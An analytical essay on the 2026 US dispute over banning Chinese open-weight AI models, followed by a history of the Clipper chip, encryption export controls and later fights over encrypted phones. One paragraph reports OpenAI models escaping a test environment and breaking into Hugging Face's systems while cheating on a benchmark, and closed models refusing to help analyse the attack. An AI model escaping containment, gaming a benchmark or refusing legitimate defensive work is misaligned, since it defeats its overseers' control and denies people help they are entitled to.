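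The signatories never use the words "freedom" or "liberty", and they don't claim a right to publish. The nearest they come to Gladstein's concern for privacy is a sentence about organisations controlling their own data. They argue mainly on economic grounds and use the word "competition" seven times. Mozilla, which organised the 2023 statement against concentrated power, signed this letter too, but the letter's main beneficiaries are customers who want to avoid depending on one supplier.

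The signatories also never name China, although the prospect of a ban on Chinese models had prompted the letter. They come closest when they warn that premature restrictions might "drive innovation overseas". Leaving China out let companies sign without defending Moonshot or answering the charge of theft, and the title let them present open weights as an American cause. But the omission left the letter's argument incomplete, because an official could accept nearly all of it and still bar Chinese models, as long as American ones replaced them. In July, few American open models were strong enough to do that.

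The signatories devote a paragraph to distillation, which they call a widely used way to improve and test models. They distinguish it from "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models", for which they recommend targeted legal and commercial remedies. They do not say where the boundary between the two lies, so Moonshot's critics and defenders could each claim that the passage supported them.

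The signatories' claim that defenders need models as good as the attackers' had support from a case that month. OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Hugging Face asked closed commercial models to analyse the attack, but they refused on security grounds. It then used GLM-5.2, which reviewed more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions.

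The episode is good evidence that a supplier's safety rules can obstruct legitimate defence. It is weaker evidence that open weights are the remedy, since closed developers could loosen the rules for vetted defenders. Anthropic already gives selected organisations early access to its cyber models through Project Glasswing. The case also does not show whether attackers or defenders gain more from strong open models, which matters most for a rule on release. NVIDIA nevertheless built on the episode quickly, launching the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July with 37 members to promote open models for security work. Membership later passed 230.

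### What each company stood to gain

How a company makes money partly predicts its position, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* points out. NVIDIA earns more when more organisations run models, whoever made them. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, adds that OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend less on NVIDIA's chips, which gives Huang a reason to seek other customers. Replit, which builds software tools on other companies' models, wants cheaper suppliers. Its president, Michele Catasta, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure", and that a ban would set "an awful precedent".

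Anthropic and OpenAI had the opposite interest. Both sell access to closed models and were preparing to go public, and free competitors of similar quality could force them to cut their prices. The New York Times reported that both had pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, citing national security. One source told Axios that every three to five months, leading laboratories or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open-source models.

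OpenAI told the newspaper that open and closed models both have a role, and that China's progress was a reason for a national framework, not an argument against openness. Its president, Greg Brockman, had told journalists on 23 July that "having more models is a good thing", though he avoided directly opposing a ban. Anthropic declined to comment, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already written that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models".

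The press accounts and the denial may both be accurate. A company can ask for sanctions on a Chinese competitor, or for safety rules that open developers would struggle to meet, without asking for a ban on all open weights. The accounts rest on anonymous officials and industry figures, some of whom were probably involved in the dispute. The New York Times drew on more than half a dozen people, so its general account is more reliable than the claim of repeated lobbying, which came from a single source.

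Business models do not fully explain who signed the letter. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX were missing on Friday and had signed by Monday, although their sources of revenue had not changed. Google sells cloud services and publishes the smaller Gemma models, and OpenAI had released gpt-oss, so neither was purely a closed developer. OpenAI also had a reason to resist federal intervention, having limited access to its GPT-5.6 model in June after talks with the administration. But the simplest explanation of the timing is that their absence had become embarrassing and signing committed them to very little.

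By 3 August, Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories, including 1789 Capital, an investment firm that Donald Trump Jr. joined in 2024, and the Chinese computer maker Lenovo. Foreign companies could sign the statement because, although its title referred to American leadership, it said little about who counted as American.

### Amodei's alternative

Amodei published his reply on Anthropic's website late on 27 July. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and said that banning American businesses from using them would be protectionist. He also argued that the ban would reduce neither of the two dangers that worried him most.

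Amodei's main fear was that an authoritarian government, most plausibly China's, might build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. He thought this danger did not depend on whether the weights were published, since the most dangerous model might be one that only the Chinese military had. He also feared that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Open weights might well be riskier in this respect, he thought, because nobody can monitor their use or withdraw them. But a ban would restrain only legitimate American businesses, which were unlikely to be the attackers.

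He asked for three other measures:

- stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and close the routes around existing controls;
- deter industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese laboratories build better models than their chips would otherwise allow;
- require safety testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, while exempting weaker ones.

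He accepted the letter's points about access, customer control and, for some uses, competition. He disagreed that broad access necessarily favours defenders, arguing that a capable model might soon help someone turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while vaccines and other defences would take years to make and distribute. He wanted tests to settle such questions.

Masnick answered that Anthropic opposed a ban but wanted to forbid everything that made open models good. He was partly right, since the strongest open-weight models came from China, and tighter limits on chips and distillation would make the next ones weaker. Amodei had argued for those limits long before Kimi K3, but they would also help Anthropic. Bill Gurley, a venture capitalist, thought the company refused to sign because open weights competed with its business strategy.

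The testing proposal was the closest thing to a compromise in the dispute, because it would restrict models based on their capabilities, not their nationality or openness. Open developers would still find the tests harder to pass. If a closed model gives dangerous help in a test, its developer can add filters on its own servers, but an open developer cannot filter the copies other people run. Amodei also acknowledged that testing would have to be global to be effective, which means Beijing would have to take part. A purely American test would not stop anyone from downloading an untested Chinese model.

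### The August framework

In August the White House completed a voluntary testing framework under an executive order on frontier AI. Companies may submit closed models to the government for review before release. The administration did not plan to publish the framework, but Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reported that the text rules out any interpretation that would restrict open models after release.

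This exemption was more generous than the European one because it covered open models of any capability. A company with a closed model might face a government review that a company publishing equally capable weights would avoid. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, noted that the best open models were largely Chinese, and said the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, an adviser in the Biden White House, thought the exemption could give Chinese companies a boost that the administration probably did not want.

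The exemption also had a practical reason. The framework relied on developers who wanted Washington's goodwill, and Moonshot and Alibaba had little reason to seek it. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, said the framework was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen, and that officials were still separately negotiating access and procurement. The exemption therefore showed that the administration did not want to restrict American open developers, but it did not settle what would happen to Chinese ones.

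### Promoting American models

According to the New York Times, after Silicon Valley's outcry the administration turned to making American models more competitive. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, introduced a bill with the same aim, the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, on 27 August, and a House subcommittee approved it on 1 September.

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would direct the Commerce Department to find out what keeps people from adopting American open models and to work with companies on removing the obstacles. The department would also assess leading models from "foreign adversaries" for risks to personal data and supply chains, for censorship, and for their ability to help with weapons. It would publish the results with a comparison of the foreign and American models' cost, performance and adoption. *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*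 (2026), a summary from Evans' office, describes nothing that would stop an American from downloading a Chinese model, although a bad official assessment could persuade a bank or hospital not to.

Evans presented the bill as part of a race against "Communist China". This national framing shapes the bill's central definition, which requires a qualified open model to come from a "U.S. person". The EU's exemption has no such nationality test. Mistral would apparently not qualify under the American bill, even though it was one of the first signatories of the July letter. *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, described the bill as a sign of "deep-seated anxiety" in Washington.

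Both sides of the argument on the American right had reason to support the bill. People who shared Sacks's fear of a duopoly could support it because it would help competitors of the closed laboratories, and opponents of China because it would help competitors of Moonshot. But it had to get through the full committee, and Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

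### Chips, distillation and the bills of December

By 15 October the government had still not blacklisted any Chinese developer over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Zhou describes a narrower response of bans on government purchasing, support for American open models and technical defences by AI companies. Anthropic, for instance, restricted customers' ability to edit a conversation's history, since distillers use such edits to draw out a model's reasoning.

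In Congress, the theft framing appears in the title of the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026). The bill's official purpose is to stop foreign adversaries from extracting key features of "closed-source, American-owned" models. It therefore targets copying, whether or not the copier publishes the result.

The administration acted more firmly on chips. On 16 November it issued a rule against Chinese companies using American chips in other countries' data centres (Tang 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, Associated Press). Overseas data centres that serve companies from China, Russia and some other countries must identify their end users. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face further licensing requirements. If the rule works, Chinese laboratories will have less computing power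 for their next models, both open and closed. The House had already passed a bill extending export controls to remote access.

Meanwhile the wider debate had moved on from Chinese models to the pace of AI development. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a month in which Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to slow down and leading executives signed a safety accord with President Trump. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. None had become law by that date.

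The MONITOR Act, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. For open weights, this review would be a regulator's only chance to prevent access. The rule would also in effect require a licence to publish, which raises constitutional questions that a limit on chip sales does not.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. Its July version, introduced by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, based coverage on computing power, revenue and spending, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office. Those thresholds would have exempted small developers of open models because of their size, while a company as large as Meta could have been covered whether its model was open or closed. That version also required large developers to protect their weights from intruders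 and treated unauthorised access to weights as a critical safety incident, which makes sense only if the weights are secret.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. For open weights, the difficult question is whether developers would still be liable after other people had retrained their models. California legislators debated the same problem for much of 2024.

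In October Politico published Anthropic's own draft bill, which the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might even make it legally harder to keep a dangerous model off the market. This seems inconsistent with Amodei's July call for mandatory testing, and it suggests that Anthropic's commercial interests affected more than its position on Chinese competitors.

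### Why there was no ban

Staff changes help explain why the idea of restrictions returned in 2026, since an important opponent had left and the hawks were more vocal, but not why it failed again. If personnel had decided the matter, the administration with more hawks should have gone further than the one that shelved the 2025 plans.

Relations with Beijing probably mattered a good deal. The administration had held back the June blacklist because of them, and in July industry officials expected no hard measures before Xi Jinping's planned visit in September. But no blacklisting had followed by mid-October, and in November Trump set off to meet Xi for the third time that year. Because another meeting was always ahead, it is difficult to tell whether the administration was delaying the blacklisting or had decided against it. But diplomacy did not stop the Commerce Department from issuing the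 November chip rule, which China was bound to dislike, on the day Trump left for Asia.

Cost to American companies and ease of enforcement explain the different treatment of chips and models better than appeals to sovereignty do. Restricting chip exports mainly hurts Chinese laboratories and the companies that supply them, and the government can enforce the restrictions by inspecting data centres and refusing licences. Restricting Chinese models would have raised prices for American startups, cloud companies and software firms, all of which could complain to the White House, and copies of the weights would have stayed in circulation.

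The administration's bad relations with Anthropic may also have been a factor, though no official has given them as a reason. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* recounts that the Pentagon blacklisted the company in February in a dispute over military use of its models. A ban on Chinese models would have helped Anthropic commercially.

The case for the letter's influence rests mostly on timing. Officials were considering sanctions and a cloud ban on 21 July, the industry objected publicly on 24 July, and the administration then changed course. The New York Times' sources connected these events, which is better evidence than the sequence alone. The sources also described executives at NVIDIA, Microsoft, Google and Meta building their case through private messages, phone calls and video conferences. Companies of that size can influence a White House without a public argument, and the same interests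 shaped the letter and the calls.

Framing may have had more effect on what the administration did instead of a ban. Officials could have responded to the industry by doing nothing, but they chose to promote American open models, a goal set by the AI Action Plan in 2025 and repeated in the letter's title. The signatories described sovereignty as organisations controlling the models they use, which gave no reason to prefer American weights to Chinese ones. Evans's bill added that preference by making nationality part of the definition.

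## The American fight over encryption in the 1990s

American officials had tried once before to control something that anyone could copy and post online. In the 1990s the Clinton administration wanted to keep foreigners from getting strong encryption and to persuade Americans to use a kind that the police could unlock. It had given up most of both plans by January 2000. Opponents argued that the plans threatened freedom and would lose sales, often making both arguments in the same letter. People who took part in the dispute or later studied it disagree about which argument won.

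### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message with a key, a secret number that the reader needs to unscramble it. If the method has no hidden shortcut, an eavesdropper must try keys one by one, so safety depends on the key's length. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. There are about 1.1 trillion 40-bit keys and 65,536 times as many 56-bit keys.

Governments had a near monopoly on serious encryption until 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography. Each person has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to them, and a private key, which is the only key that can decrypt it. This let strangers write to each other in secret without first meeting to exchange a key. By the early 1990s companies wanted encryption for their networks, and some individuals wanted it for their email.

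People in the United States could legally use whatever encryption they liked, but they needed a licence from the State Department to export it. The government classed encryption as a munition, under the same rules as rocket launchers. Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015) explain in *Doomed to Repeat History?* that the department refused most applications to export software with keys longer than 40 bits, though it was more lenient with products for protecting financial data. Officials feared that if strong encryption spread abroad, the National Security Agency (NSA) would be unable to read the foreign communications it intercepted.

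The limit affected Americans too. Large companies such as Microsoft and Lotus made a weaker version of their software for foreign customers. Many smaller companies couldn't afford to make two versions, so they sold the weaker one to everybody.

### How the Clipper chip was meant to work

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt calls on an ordinary telephone. Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the government feared criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The NSA hurriedly designed an alternative, and AT&T agreed to use it in return for a large government order.

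The White House (1993) announced the alternative, the Clipper chip, on 16 April 1993. The chip used a secret NSA method, Skipjack, with 80-bit keys, which made it far stronger than most commercial products. It also relied on key escrow, a scheme in which copies of encryption keys are held so that the authorities can obtain them. Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, describes the procedure:

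1. The two telephones agree on an 80-bit session key for that call alone.
2. The chip assembles a 128-bit packet, the Law Enforcement Access Field. The packet contains the chip's 32-bit serial number, a copy of the session key and a 16-bit checksum, a short number computed from other data so that the receiver can detect errors. The chip encrypts the copy of the session key with a unit key that belongs to that chip only, then encrypts the whole packet with a "family key" that all the chips share.
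3. The chip sends the packet ahead of the conversation. The chip at the other end refuses to decrypt anything until it has received a valid packet.
4. Agents with a wiretap record the packet and the call. They open the packet with the family key and read the serial number.
5. They send the serial number to two escrow agencies, one in the Commerce Department and one in the Treasury. Each returns its share of the unit key, which is useless without the other.
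6. The agents combine the shares into the unit key, use it to recover the session key, and decrypt the call.

Splitting the unit key protected users against one corrupt agency, but not against a government whose agencies cooperated. The unit key also never changed, so anyone who obtained it could decrypt every recorded call the chip had made.

The chip was voluntary from the start. Officials hoped that government purchases would make it the market standard. They also offered manufacturers the right to export it, which mattered more than the orders.

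### Blaze's flaw

Blaze wondered what would stop somebody from using Skipjack without sending a usable packet. The receiving chip did not have the sender's unit key, so it could not verify the session key inside the packet. It could check only the 16-bit checksum, which has 65,536 possible values.

A user could therefore feed random 128-bit strings to a chip until it accepted one. This would take about 65,536 attempts, a small job for a computer even then. If the user sent that string in place of the real packet, the other telephone would accept it and the call would still be strongly encrypted, but an agent who opened the packet would find meaningless data. The New York Times reported the discovery on its front page in June 1994.

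The flaw let users lock out the police, which undermined the only reason for having escrow, though it did not help eavesdroppers. NIST (1994), the standards agency in the Commerce Department, replied that the scheme had met its design objective and that nobody had to use it. The reply was partly convincing, because a criminal who wanted privacy could use a different product with much less trouble. But NIST was also conceding Senator Patrick Leahy's point. In May, in testimony collected by Elon University, he had doubted that any sophisticated criminal would choose the one code to which the government held the keys.

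Kehl and colleagues call Blaze's paper the chip's "final death blow". Blaze thinks it may have hastened Clipper's end, but that the chip would have failed even with a sound checksum. A database of everyone's keys would have been an excellent target for spies. Software could by then encrypt data at almost no cost, while Clipper required special hardware. AT&T's telephone device, which cost more than $1,000, was the only full product that any company built on the chip.

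### Privacy, sales and wiretaps

The best-known voice for liberty was Phil Zimmermann, a programmer who in 1991 released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email and files. Zimmermann compared ordinary email to postcards and wanted people to take their privacy "into their own hands". He wrote that "If privacy is outlawed, only outlaws will have privacy", echoing a gun owners' slogan. Copies of PGP soon reached foreign users over the internet, and the Justice Department investigated him for three years for possible export violations before closing the case in 1996. Blockworks' *Why the fight for Bitcoin to exist might not be over yet* notes that prosecutors never brought charges, and that supporters had printed PGP's source code as a book to get around the export rules.

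The cypherpunks, a loose network of programmers who organised by mailing list, went further. Eric Hughes, one of their founders, said the Clipper plan "creates the ears of Big Brother", and the group planned a boycott of AT&T. *The Cyphernomicon* (May, 1994), a guide to the cypherpunks by another founder, calls Clipper the movement's "main unifying force". More conventional groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), testified to Congress and circulated petitions, one with over 50,000 signatures.

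Diffie appealed to self-reliance, arguing that public-key cryptography had freed users from having to trust a third party with their keys and that escrow would bring the third party back. Alex Gladstein's dissident, who avoids ChatGPT because a company would hold a record of her plans, likewise objects to relying on somebody else's good faith.

In May 1993, 26 large computer manufacturers, including Apple, IBM and AT&T itself, questioned whether Clipper was commercially viable. Companies later complained that export limits were losing them foreign markets to foreign firms. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a think tank, projected losses of $35 billion to $95 billion over five years, or at least $7 billion a year. Sales of products using the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the 56-bit federal standard, were about $125 million in 1993, so the projection must have counted much more than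 encryption products or assumed extraordinary growth. Better evidence comes from a 1996 report in which the Commerce Department and the NSA acknowledged that some firms' exports might grow by "orders of magnitude" under looser rules, a gain neither agency had a reason to exaggerate.

The government spoke of drug dealers, terrorists and spies, but the White House announcement also promised to protect "the privacy of law-abiding Americans". Dorothy Denning, a Georgetown computer scientist who led an outside review of Skipjack and found no significant weakness, defended escrow as a balance between private and public interests. Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief counsel, was less diplomatic. In a Wired article quoted in *Clipper (The Escrowed Encryption Standard)*, he attributed the opposition to "romantic high-tech anarchism".

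Public opinion seems to have favoured the critics. In March 1994 Time (1994) reported a poll of 1,000 Americans in which two-thirds thought the privacy of phone calls more important than preserving police wiretaps. When the pollsters told people about Clipper, 80 percent opposed it. A contributor to the Cypherpunks mailing list (1994) asked what people had been told, since the pollsters could have described the chip as an NSA plot or as a measure against the mafia. That is a fair objection, and both May and Kehl and colleagues repeat the 80 percent figure without mentioning it. The two-thirds figure is more reliable because people could answer that question without having the chip explained to them.

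NIST asked for comments on the proposal and received 320, of which two were favourable. The government still adopted the chip as a federal standard in February 1994, and it did not reverse the decision after the poll a month later.

### Trading key length for access

After Clipper failed, officials looked for escrow terms that companies would accept. Congress had already compromised in 1994 with the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, which required telephone companies to keep their networks open to lawful wiretaps but did not require them to decrypt what customers had encrypted themselves. Privacy groups had pressed hard for that exception.

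In 1995 the administration proposed letting companies export software with keys of up to 64 bits if government-certified private agents held copies of the keys. Critics called the proposal "Clipper II". That year Senator Charles Grassley introduced a bill that would have made it a crime to distribute encryption without a back door over any network that foreigners could reach, including the internet. The bill did not pass.

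In May 1996, a committee of 16 experts sought a middle position in the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The report argued that it was misleading to set privacy against security, because encryption that protects a company's trade secrets also prevents economic espionage, and encryption that protects banks and power grids serves national defence. The 13 members with clearance to see classified material added that this material was not essential to the debate, which undercut officials' argument that critics would think differently if they knew what the government knew.

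The committee recommended that no law bar any form of encryption within the United States, and warned that a ban on unescrowed products would raise free-speech problems. It proposed relaxing export controls without abolishing them. 56-bit products would become easy to export, and stronger ones could go to approved companies that would give the authorities access on lawful request. The committee thought the government should try escrow on its own systems before pressing others to adopt it. Herb Lin, who directed the study, told a reporter that the idea was to "use market forces rather than fight them", according to Nextgov/FCW's *NRC report urges shift in info security policies* (1996).

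Vice President Al Gore announced a new policy that October and called it broadly consistent with the committee's advice. It adopted the committee's 56-bit figure but added the condition that companies commit to key recovery. In November President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of goods with both civilian and military uses. The rule that followed, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they committed to building or selling "recoverable" ones, whose contents officials could read without the user's knowledge. Companies had to submit a business plan and meet its milestones to renew their permission every six months. Products that already had approved key recovery could be exported with stronger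 encryption.

The Bureau made two points in the preamble that matter for the later outcome. Clinton had determined that encryption exports could do harm even when comparable foreign products were already on sale, so exporters could not use the ordinary procedure for lifting controls on goods available abroad. Encryption source code in electronic form also remained controlled even when it was publicly available, although a printed book containing the same code could be exported freely. The engineer Phil Karn had exposed this inconsistency in 1994, when the State Department cleared a cryptography textbook for export but not a floppy disk of the code printed in it.

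Privacy groups rejected the bargain. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *President Takes First Steps Towards Clipper 3.1.1* (1996) called it a global surveillance mechanism without privacy safeguards. In 1997 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, declined an American request to endorse key recovery, and the European Commission rejected the idea as ineffective and bad for growth. Eleven leading cryptographers, including Blaze and Diffie, concluded that a worldwide key recovery system would be less secure, more expensive and beyond what the field knew how to build.

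### The machine that broke a 56-bit key

By then 56-bit keys were no longer strong. Officials had said that breaking DES would take huge networks of computers many months, so the EFF built a machine to prove them wrong. According to the EFF, it cost less than $250,000 and in July 1998 found a key in 56 hours, against a previous record of 39 days by tens of thousands of networked computers. It tried 88 billion keys a second and found the right one after searching about a quarter of the possible keys. According to Dr. Dobb's Journal's *The Current State of DES* (1998), the average search would take 4.5 days, and cryptographers had predicted the falling cost of such a machine quite accurately since the 1970s. In January 1999 the machine and a worldwide team of volunteers found another key in under 23 hours (EFF, 1999).

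The table lists the government's successive offers and how long a machine as fast as the 1998 one would need to try every key. The times are based on the EFF's figure of 88 billion keys a second and assume equally fast hardware for each encryption method.

| Offer | Longest key for export | Main condition | Time to try every key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1996 | 40 bits for most software | Review by officials | 12 seconds |
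| 1995 proposal | 64 bits | Certified agents hold the keys | Over 6 years |
| December 1996 rule | 56 bits | Commitment to key recovery | 9 to 10 days |
| September 1998 announcement | 56 bits | No key recovery | 9 to 10 days |
| January 2000 rule | Any length | Technical review for most products | At 128 bits, far longer than the age of the universe |

The EFF was open about its political purpose, but it's hard to show that the machine changed policy. Two months later Gore dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit exports. The two-year bargain was about to expire anyway, and the administration had been negotiating with industry for months. The machine may even have made the concession easier, since the NSA would have little trouble breaking encryption that a small nonprofit could break. It more clearly affected companies, which now had less reason to accept key recovery in return for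 permission to export 56-bit encryption.

### What the January 2000 rules freed

On 16 September 1999 the White House announced that it would lift nearly all export controls on retail encryption, over the objections of the Justice Department and the FBI. The timing surprised even the campaigners. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) put the policy into effect on 14 January. Companies could export products of any key length to individuals and businesses, and retail products to foreign governments. Most products still needed a technical review before sale, non-retail sales to governments needed a licence, and exports to seven countries that Washington accused of supporting terrorism remained banned.

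Published source code got the lightest treatment. A programmer could post it online without review if he charged no royalty for products built with it and emailed the Bureau the code's web address by the time it went up. Anyone in the world could then download it, and the Bureau would not treat the posting as a knowing export to a forbidden country. The Bureau said it made the change partly to take account of "open source" development. This exemption is the closest precedent for one covering open weights, and officials granted it while still reviewing many commercial products. The AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 repeated the arrangement on a larger scale, exempting open-weight models and requiring licences for the most advanced closed ones.

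### Why the government gave up

Kehl and colleagues credit a long campaign by privacy groups, technical experts and companies, and argue that the result was "neither a foregone conclusion nor a happy accident". They work at the Open Technology Institute, an advocacy group, and wrote in 2015 to discourage a revival of the same policies, so they had reason to view campaigning favorably. *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a scholarly article on the end of key escrow, argues instead that the deciding factor was industry's claim that the policy would limit the global growth of American technology companies. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, likewise trace the new rules to a long "tug of war" between computer companies and officials.

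Diffie's role shows how hard it is to separate the two causes. In 1993 he told Congress that Clipper would damage both business and civil rights, and the next year he signed a letter against it with other cryptographers and privacy advocates. By 2000 he worked for Sun Microsystems, and he and Landau measured their seven years of effort by an "improved environment for Sun development and Sun marketing".

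The order of events favours the commercial explanation. Liberty arguments were loudest in 1993 and 1994, and the government adopted Clipper anyway. The arguments were much the same in 1999, but the market had changed. By June of that year, researchers at George Washington University had counted over 500 foreign companies making or distributing encryption products in nearly 70 countries, and the products were comparable in quality to American ones. A bill to free exports had 258 sponsors in the House, well over half its members. That October, National Journal pointed to foreign development and to Washington's failure to secure an international agreement. The government's stated position also changed. In 1996 Clinton had ruled out foreign availability as a ground for lifting controls. In the January 2000 rule, the Bureau promised that American exporters would not suffer if the European Union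 freed its own trade, and in October 2000 it relaxed the rules for exports to EU countries and other allies.

Liberty arguments also had some effect. In 1996 companies could have exported strong encryption by accepting key recovery, and some were willing to deal, as AT&T had been in 1993. Privacy International's *Fighting the global crypto wars* says that industry was "often tempted" and that campaigners had to keep up the pressure. Companies also stood to lose foreign sales because customers such as foreign banks did not want products that American agents could unlock. The business case therefore depended largely on customers' wish for privacy, which the cypherpunks were defending.

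The government, however, had never taken away the freedom to use encryption within the United States. Clipper was voluntary when first announced, and the National Research Council described its recommendation against a domestic ban as reinforcing existing policy. Campaigners did not create this freedom, though they may have protected it from bills like Grassley's.

Arguments about liberty probably had their greatest influence on the rules for source code. Companies had less at stake in free software than in their own products, and the government was defending lawsuits in which Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger argued that code is speech. The Bureau did not cite those cases as a reason for the exemption, but it replaced the licence with an email notice, which removed much of what the plaintiffs objected to.

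Technical failure explains the end of Clipper better than it explains the end of export controls. The historian Jillian Foley (2019) observes that, without political agreement, the argument shifted to mathematics and engineering. Critics did well in that argument because they could show that a checksum was too short or a key too weak without settling how much privacy people deserved.

The decision also survived the attacks of September 2001, after which the security framing was as strong as it has ever been. Diffie and Landau titled their article on the subject *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*. One reason may be that the police lost less than they had feared. Blaze reports that in 2010 investigators met encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps, and that it never kept them from the evidence. They could usually get the message from a computer at one end, where it was not encrypted.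 That became harder once Apple and others began to encrypt phones by default, and the argument began again.

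## Fights over access to encrypted messages and devices since 2013

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents showing how much internet traffic American and British agencies collected. Technology companies responded by encrypting more and building products whose data they could not read themselves. From September 2014 Apple designed the iPhone so that the company could no longer extract data from a locked phone, as it had done for police with a warrant. Messaging services adopted end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender's and the recipient's devices hold the keys. The FBI's director, James Comey, complained that investigators were "going dark".

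Officials now wanted companies to provide access on demand, whereas under Clipper agencies would have held everybody's keys. Opponents everywhere gave much the same answer, that a weakness made for the police would also help criminals and foreign spies, and that people have a right to private communication. Yet the disputes in the United States, Australia, Britain and the European Union ended very differently.

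### The San Bernardino phone

In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered the husband's work iPhone, which was locked with a passcode. The phone imposed longer and longer delays between guesses and might erase its data after ten wrong ones. On 16 February 2016 a federal magistrate ordered Apple to write software, for that phone only, that would remove both obstacles and let a computer enter the guesses. She relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders needed to make their other orders effective.

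Without those obstacles, the passcode offered little protection. Checking a guess took the phone about 80 milliseconds, so a computer could try all 10,000 four-digit codes in about 13 minutes and all one million six-digit codes in about 22 hours. The FBI could not supply the software itself, because an iPhone accepts only system software that Apple has signed with a secret key. The demand made sense only because Apple still controlled which system software the phone would run after it was sold. Developers have no such control over an open-weight model on somebody else's computer.

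In February 2016 a federal court ordered Apple to write software to help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers. Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, warned customers that the order would "undermine the very freedoms and liberty our government is meant to protect". He argued that the software could not be limited to one phone, and Manhattan's district attorney said he had 175 locked iPhones waiting to be opened. The government replied that it was investigating terrorism and that its request was narrow. It had a warrant, the attacker was dead, and the county that owned the phone had agreed to the search. A Pew survey that month found that 51 percent of Americans thought Apple should unlock the phone and 38 percent thought it should not.

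The government withdrew the case before any court settled the matter. On 21 March, the day before the hearing, it said an outside party had shown it another way into the phone, and it dropped the case a week later. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2018 that FBI specialists had not asked all their contractors for help before the government told the court that only Apple could help. One contractor was by then about 90 percent of the way to a solution. In a separate drug case in February, a magistrate in Brooklyn had refused a similar order against Apple, but his decision did not bind other courts.

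Congress passed no law either. Senators Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein circulated a draft bill that would have required companies to hand over readable data under a court order, but never formally introduced it. Police forces bought tools for breaking into phones instead. Apple kept its encryption, but the FBI stopped pressing it only because the bureau had what it wanted from this phone. The liberty argument had not persuaded most of the public, and no court had ruled decisively on it.

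### Australia's limit on "systemic weakness"

Australian ministers asked Parliament for a law giving authorities access to encrypted messages, citing terrorists and child abusers. Prime Minister Malcolm Turnbull made a sovereignty argument against encryption in 2017. When a reporter asked whether mathematics might make the plan unworkable, he replied that "the only law that applies in Australia is the law of Australia". Parliament passed the Assistance and Access Act on 6 December 2018, its last sitting day of the year. The Labor opposition had wanted further amendments but dropped them rather than delay the bill over the summer.

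The act covers companies anywhere whose services have users in Australia. It gives police and intelligence agencies three tools:

- a technical assistance request, which a company may refuse;
- a technical assistance notice, which compels a company to help by means it already has;
- a technical capability notice, which compels a company to build a new means of helping, and which needs the approval of two ministers.

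A company that defies a compulsory notice risks a fine of about A$10 million. Police may use the tools only for offences that carry at least three years in prison.

The compromise banned any notice that would make a company build a "systemic weakness" into its encryption or leave one unrepaired. Officials also can't require a company to build a new ability to decrypt. A weakness is systemic if it affects "a whole class of technology", but not if the company introduces it selectively into devices or services connected with a particular person. Even a selective weakness is forbidden if it is likely to jeopardise the security of other people's information.

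An order to remove end-to-end encryption from a messaging app would plainly fail this test, while an order to send one suspect an altered version of the app might pass. The San Bernardino demand is harder to judge. The FBI asked for software that would work on one phone, which sounds selective, but Apple said the software's existence would endanger every similar phone. Under the Australian wording, the two sides would still have had to argue over how likely that danger was. A company can ask for an assessment by a technical expert and a retired judge, but the government appoints them.

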